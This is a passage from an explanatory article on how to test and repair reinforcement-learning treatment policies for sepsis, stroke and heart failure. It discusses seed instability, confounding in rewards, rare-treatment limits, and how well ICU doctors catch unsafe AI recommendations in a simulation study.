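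*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) repeats its main comparisons with five seeds and reports consistent patterns. Those comparisons cover the distributions of patient states and total rewards, which could stay the same even if individual recommendations changed. The abstract of *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records* (2024) describes its model as "stably generated", but smooth training doesn't by itself show that a second run would recommend the same doses.

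Repeated evaluation can't replace retraining either. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) estimates each policy's value with three models trained from different seeds, which guards against an estimate that is high by chance for a given policy. *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025) ran a hospital scheduling policy through 365 simulated days but trained it only once because of the computation required. It lists the unknown variation between training seeds as a limitation.

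Five seeds may also be too few. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an analysis of video-game benchmarks in which comparisons based on five runs found a false difference more than half the time. The survey recommends averaging only the middle half of the runs, which is sensible for comparing algorithms. But a safety test should report the worst run, because a hospital could end up using the policy from that run.

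Input rankings can change between training runs even when the policy's recommendations stay the same. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained networks from different seeds to imitate the same expert decisions. They used exact verification software to find policies that behaved identically in a simulated environment but ranked their inputs differently on a gradient measure. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of prediction models, also reports that equally good models often give conflicting input scores.

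A changed ranking alone therefore does not prove that the recommendations are unstable, so the tester should also compare sweeps. The policies may also give different recommendations for edited records that the simulated environment never produces. Gross and colleagues found that combining such policies made them more robust when the environment changed, which supports combining several policies to fix instability.

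### Thin records and sicker patients

If every retrained policy cuts the vasopressor at a MAP of 50, the tester can next count how often clinicians gave each dose to similar patients. Suppose they gave the lowest non-zero level to 2% of these patients and level 3 to 45%. The policy recommends the low dose because its Q-value is 62, compared with 55 for level 3. If the tester forbids any treatment that clinicians chose less than 5% of the time, the policy recommends level 3 instead. The sweep then passes, which confirms that the test failed because the data had too few examples of the low dose in similar patients.

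Applying this limit to the finished policy helps diagnose the failure but only partly repairs it. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* notes that learning from fixed records can overestimate the value of poorly supported treatments. The program calculates each state's value from the states that follow it, so the inflated value of 62 also raises the values of earlier treatments that lead to a MAP of 50. Retraining with the limit in place removes those errors too.

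Now suppose clinicians often gave both doses, and patients on the higher dose died more often. A limit on rare treatments won't help, because neither dose is rare. The tester should compare the two doses among patients with similar lactate, SOFA scores and current vasopressor doses. If the difference in deaths shrinks or reverses, sicker patients were getting the higher dose, and training has to adjust for these measures of severity. Algorithms that stay close to recorded care don't do this automatically, and Zhao warns that they "cannot repair unidentified causal effects". If clinicians acted on something nobody recorded, such as how a patient looked, the designers may have to leave the decision to them.

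### A reward that measured how sick patients were

Confounding can also enter through the reward, which Rhee calls reward-embedded confounding. In Rhee's study, the policy chose among six drug strategies for preventing another stroke, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The reward was based on disability at three months, so it partly measured how severe the stroke had been on arrival.

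To check for it, Rhee trained a separate model to predict three-month disability from 743 facts recorded before treatment. The model explained 70% of the variation. Rhee then subtracted its prediction from each patient's actual disability, so the reward measured only how much better or worse the patient did than expected. Rhee similarly corrected a second part of the reward, a penalty for getting worse within 72 hours. The table gives the policy's estimated gain over physicians with each combination. The 0.006 figure is calculated from the average effects in the paper.

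| | Original early-worsening penalty | Corrected early-worsening penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original disability reward | +0.0101 | about +0.006 |
| Corrected disability reward | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

Correcting only the disability reward turned the gain into a loss. Rhee reports that this step accounts for 218.6% of the total change. The figure exceeds 100% because the estimate fell below its final level before partly recovering. That recovery wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.279), so the percentage is much less precise than it looks. The pattern is more convincing because it recurred with disability after one year, where the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

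In principle, subtracting a prediction made on arrival can't change the true difference between two policies, because both treat the same patients and so lose the same amount. The large change therefore suggests that the original estimate counted differences between patients as effects of treatment. The prediction used 743 facts, while the policy's state had only 421 inputs, so the correction may also have removed confounding by facts missing from the state. But the corrected formula also drops an extra penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, which could explain part of the change.

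A standard check, the E-value, had missed the problem. It measures how strongly a hidden confounder would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The original gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which seems to require an implausibly strong confounder. According to Rhee, the check missed the problem because the E-value concerns hidden factors, while this confounding came from recorded severity inside the reward. The calculation also inflates the number. It takes the exponential of the gain divided by its standard error, so an E-value of 18 means only that the gain was about 2.2 standard errors above zero. More data would raise the E-value even if the gain stayed the same.

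After a failed directional test, designers can retrain the policy with a corrected reward and repeat the test. If the wrong response disappears, the policy had probably learned it from a reward that partly reflected illness severity. Rhee's results concern estimated value, so they don't show how often retraining would remove a wrong response. The correction can also remove part of the real treatment effect, up to 27% by Rhee's cautious estimate. Results may also differ for sepsis, because 98.3% of the inputs in the stroke study hardly changed between the two decisions.

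Other reward problems call for retraining the policy with several reasonable alternative rewards. If small changes to the reward produce very different policies, Zhao writes, the study "has discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner". Each policy's estimated value is in the units of its own reward, so designers can't choose between the policies by comparing these values. Tan and colleagues compared such policies on outcomes outside the reward, such as the time until a patient's circulation was stable without vasopressors. Input tests also allow a fair comparison, provided the expected responses don't come from one of the rewards.

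### Missing inputs and shortcuts

Designers can fix confounding caused by a missing input if the hospital recorded that information somewhere. In the invented sweep, some MAP readings of 50 might have come from a badly placed pressure sensor. A nurse who knew this would have kept the vasopressor low, and the patient would have done well. If the program lacked this information, it would learn that low doses work at a MAP of 50. To test this explanation, the designers can add arm-cuff pressure to two simple models, one that predicts the clinicians' dose and one that predicts survival. If both predictions improve, cuff pressure belongs in the state. The past doses in Lu and colleagues' study are another input of this kind.

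To conclude that a policy relies on a shortcut, the tester needs to rule out other explanations and also find positive evidence of the shortcut. For the weekend flag, that evidence would be that every retrained policy responds to the flag, that the flag has more influence than random decoy inputs, and that the records show a matching pattern, such as weekend teams starting vasopressors earlier.

### Comparing the repairs

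| Repair | Best suited to | Main drawback | What to look at most closely afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an input | shortcut | other inputs may supply the same information | invariance tests on likely substitutes |
| Add an input | missing confounder or effect modifier | fewer similar patients to learn from | tests of the new input and those related to it |
| Add a penalty to the reward | harmful choices the reward ignored | the program can accept the penalty in exchange for a higher estimated benefit | hazard scenarios, and sweeps across the penalty's threshold |
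| Limit rare treatments | thin data support | blocks good treatments that clinicians seldom use | sweeps among the mildest and sickest patients |
| Use a simpler policy | instability, or faults nobody can trace | less tailored treatment | the whole set of tests, and how often the policy leaves the decision to clinicians |

Choosing the size of a penalty is harder than adding one. For example, if survival scores +100 and death −100, the 30-point penalty in the retrained AI Clinician offsets a 15-percentage-point increase in the probability of survival, ignoring discounting. A policy would still recommend the hazardous treatment whenever it overestimated the survival benefit by more than that, which can easily happen when there is little data.

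Zhao therefore advises against relying on penalties alone for treatments that a policy must never choose. A fixed rule can block them. In Rhee's study, a rule based on clinical guidelines caught violations at a rate of 6%. But a rule only covers the cases written into it. If it forbids low doses below a MAP of 55, the policy may still make the same mistake at 56, so the sweep should continue above 55.

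If a policy may only recommend treatments that at least 5% of clinicians use, it can never recommend a better treatment that only 3% use. This limit also doesn't prevent the policy from preferring a common treatment for the wrong reason.

In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) combined a limit on rare treatments with a much simpler policy. Their policy decided once a day whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys remove excess fluid. They trained it on 29,765 hospital stays and tested it on 6,805 later ones. The policy sorted patients into 60 states. In 36 of them, the choice seemed to make little difference to the outcome, so the policy deferred to the clinician. In 22 it recommended what most clinicians did, and in only two did it recommend something else.

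The policy still needs input tests, even though a doctor can read its list of 60 recommendations in a few minutes. A neural network and a clustering program assign each patient to a state based on 243 numbers, and the list doesn't show which measurement would move a patient from one row to another. The tester should also report how many edited records fall in the 36 deferring states, because the policy gives no advice in those states.

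Deferring made the policy much easier to evaluate. Without it, no policy met the minimum effective sample size that Lee and colleagues required. They also chose the states and settings by comparing results across ten splits of the data. When they used one split and one definition of the states, the worst policy scored 2.48 points below clinicians on a scale from −100 to 100, while the full method scored 1.03 above. This comparison probably overstates the full method's advantage, because its score is identical to the single result in the main analysis, while the other score is the worst of several runs.

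After any retraining, the tester has to rerun the whole set of tests, on several seeds, because repairing one response can change others. If the fault was only in an edited record, the tester need only repeat the tests that used that edit. After enough rounds of repair, the designers will find a version that passes by luck. Withholding some patients and some expectations from them until the last round helps guard against this.

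### Fault or discovery

Sometimes a surprising response remains after every check, and the designers argue that the policy is right and the expectation wrong. This isn't unreasonable, since hospitals want such policies because current practice may not be the best possible, and nobody knows the ideal doses of fluid and vasopressor for an individual patient with sepsis. If every departure from clinical opinion counted as a fault, repeated testing would slowly turn the policy into a copy of that opinion. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, describe this difficulty as a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which a system may give better advice than doctors on average but doesn't give them the context to tell when it is wrong.

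The opposing argument is that clinical plausibility is the main check available before a trial, because value estimates can share the policy's errors. If designers can set aside a failed test whenever they have an explanation, the test no longer protects patients.

Past surprises also give reason for caution. The 2018 finding that policies withheld treatment from the sickest patients turned out to reflect a lack of data. In Rhee's study, the policy's estimated gain was largest in hospitals whose doctors disagreed with it most, which looked like evidence that those doctors could improve. After Rhee corrected the reward, the correlation between gain and agreement across the 20 hospitals shrank from −0.495 to −0.026.

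The two unusual states in Lee and colleagues' policy show how hard it can be to judge a possible discovery. The policy always recommended a diuretic in these states, while clinicians gave one about a third of the time. Among patients who passed through them, estimated mortality was 2.2% under the policy and 3.8% under clinicians. The researchers suggest that clinicians withheld the diuretic because these patients were older and had mild kidney impairment. They also suggest that the patients had excess fluid, as indicated by high levels of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain.

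That explanation came after the result, and it fits only one of the states well. Average BNP was 540 in one state but 406 in the other, barely above the whole group's 397. Alternatively, doctors may have given diuretics to patients who seemed strong enough to tolerate them and who would have done better anyway.

It is most cautious to record the response as a failure and then look for evidence that could overturn that judgment. Lu and colleagues suggest training policies under many different settings and looking for recommendations they share. Experts could then judge those recommendations, and epidemiologists could estimate their effects with more stable methods. Agreement between the policies would rule out an accident of training, though policies that learned from the same confounded records could all make the same mistake. Testing on records from another hospital would provide stronger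 evidence, particularly if the designers predicted the result in advance.

How far the recommendation departs from normal care also matters. Clinicians already favoured a diuretic in a third of their decisions in Lee and colleagues' two states, so a trial there would compare two ordinary treatments. It would be much harder to justify a trial of cutting the vasopressor by three quarters as a patient's blood pressure falls to 50. Treating a real discovery as a fault also leaves patients without the better treatment until someone tests it. That mistake is reversible, unlike harm to a patient who follows faulty advice.

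### What doctors catch at the bedside

A hospital might accept some remaining faults because a doctor will review every recommendation. Festor and colleagues tested how well this safeguard works by placing 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a chart and an actor playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing a computer's recommendation. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor. They then asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

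Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They either stopped the treatment or asked for a senior opinion for 92% of the unsafe recommendations. The paper's abstract compares that 92% with the 29%, although the 29% doesn't include requests for help. Doctors would not have stopped the treatment in about 13 of 76 unsafe cases, and in about six of those they didn't ask for help either. When the actor playing the nurse argued for the unsafe treatment, two junior doctors changed their minds and accepted it.

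These figures probably overstate how well doctors would catch the faults that input tests look for. The unsafe recommendations were extreme doses, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made them easier to stop. Ren and Liao's policy cut treatment by only about 15% as lactate rose. The doctors in the simulation varied widely in their initial doses for the same patient, so a dose 15% too low would be hard to notice.

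The doctors had no time pressure, and a third of the recommendations they saw were unsafe. On a real ward, the share of unsafe recommendations would presumably be much smaller. If it were 2%, and doctors stopped recommendations at the same rates, 1,000 recommendations would lead to about 17 correct stops and 284 unnecessary ones. Doctors who were wrong that often might soon stop objecting. Rejecting safe advice so often would also waste any real discoveries the policy had made.

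Explanations didn't help much. The screen showed four kinds of explanation, including the five most important inputs and the difference in Q-value between the recommended treatment and the alternatives. Eye-tracking, which worked for 19 of the doctors, showed that they looked more at the screen when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at the explanations or look back more often at the monitor or the chart. Even advice that doctors distrusted may have influenced them. After an unsafe recommendation, the average vasopressor dose shifted by 0.08 µg/kg/min, as much as the width of the lowest non-zero level in Sun and Tang's table.

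A bedside doctor also sees only one version of each patient. The invented policy's 0.9 on a Saturday and its 0.7 on a Friday would each look reasonable for someone in shock. Only a tester who runs the same record with both days would see the weekend effect.
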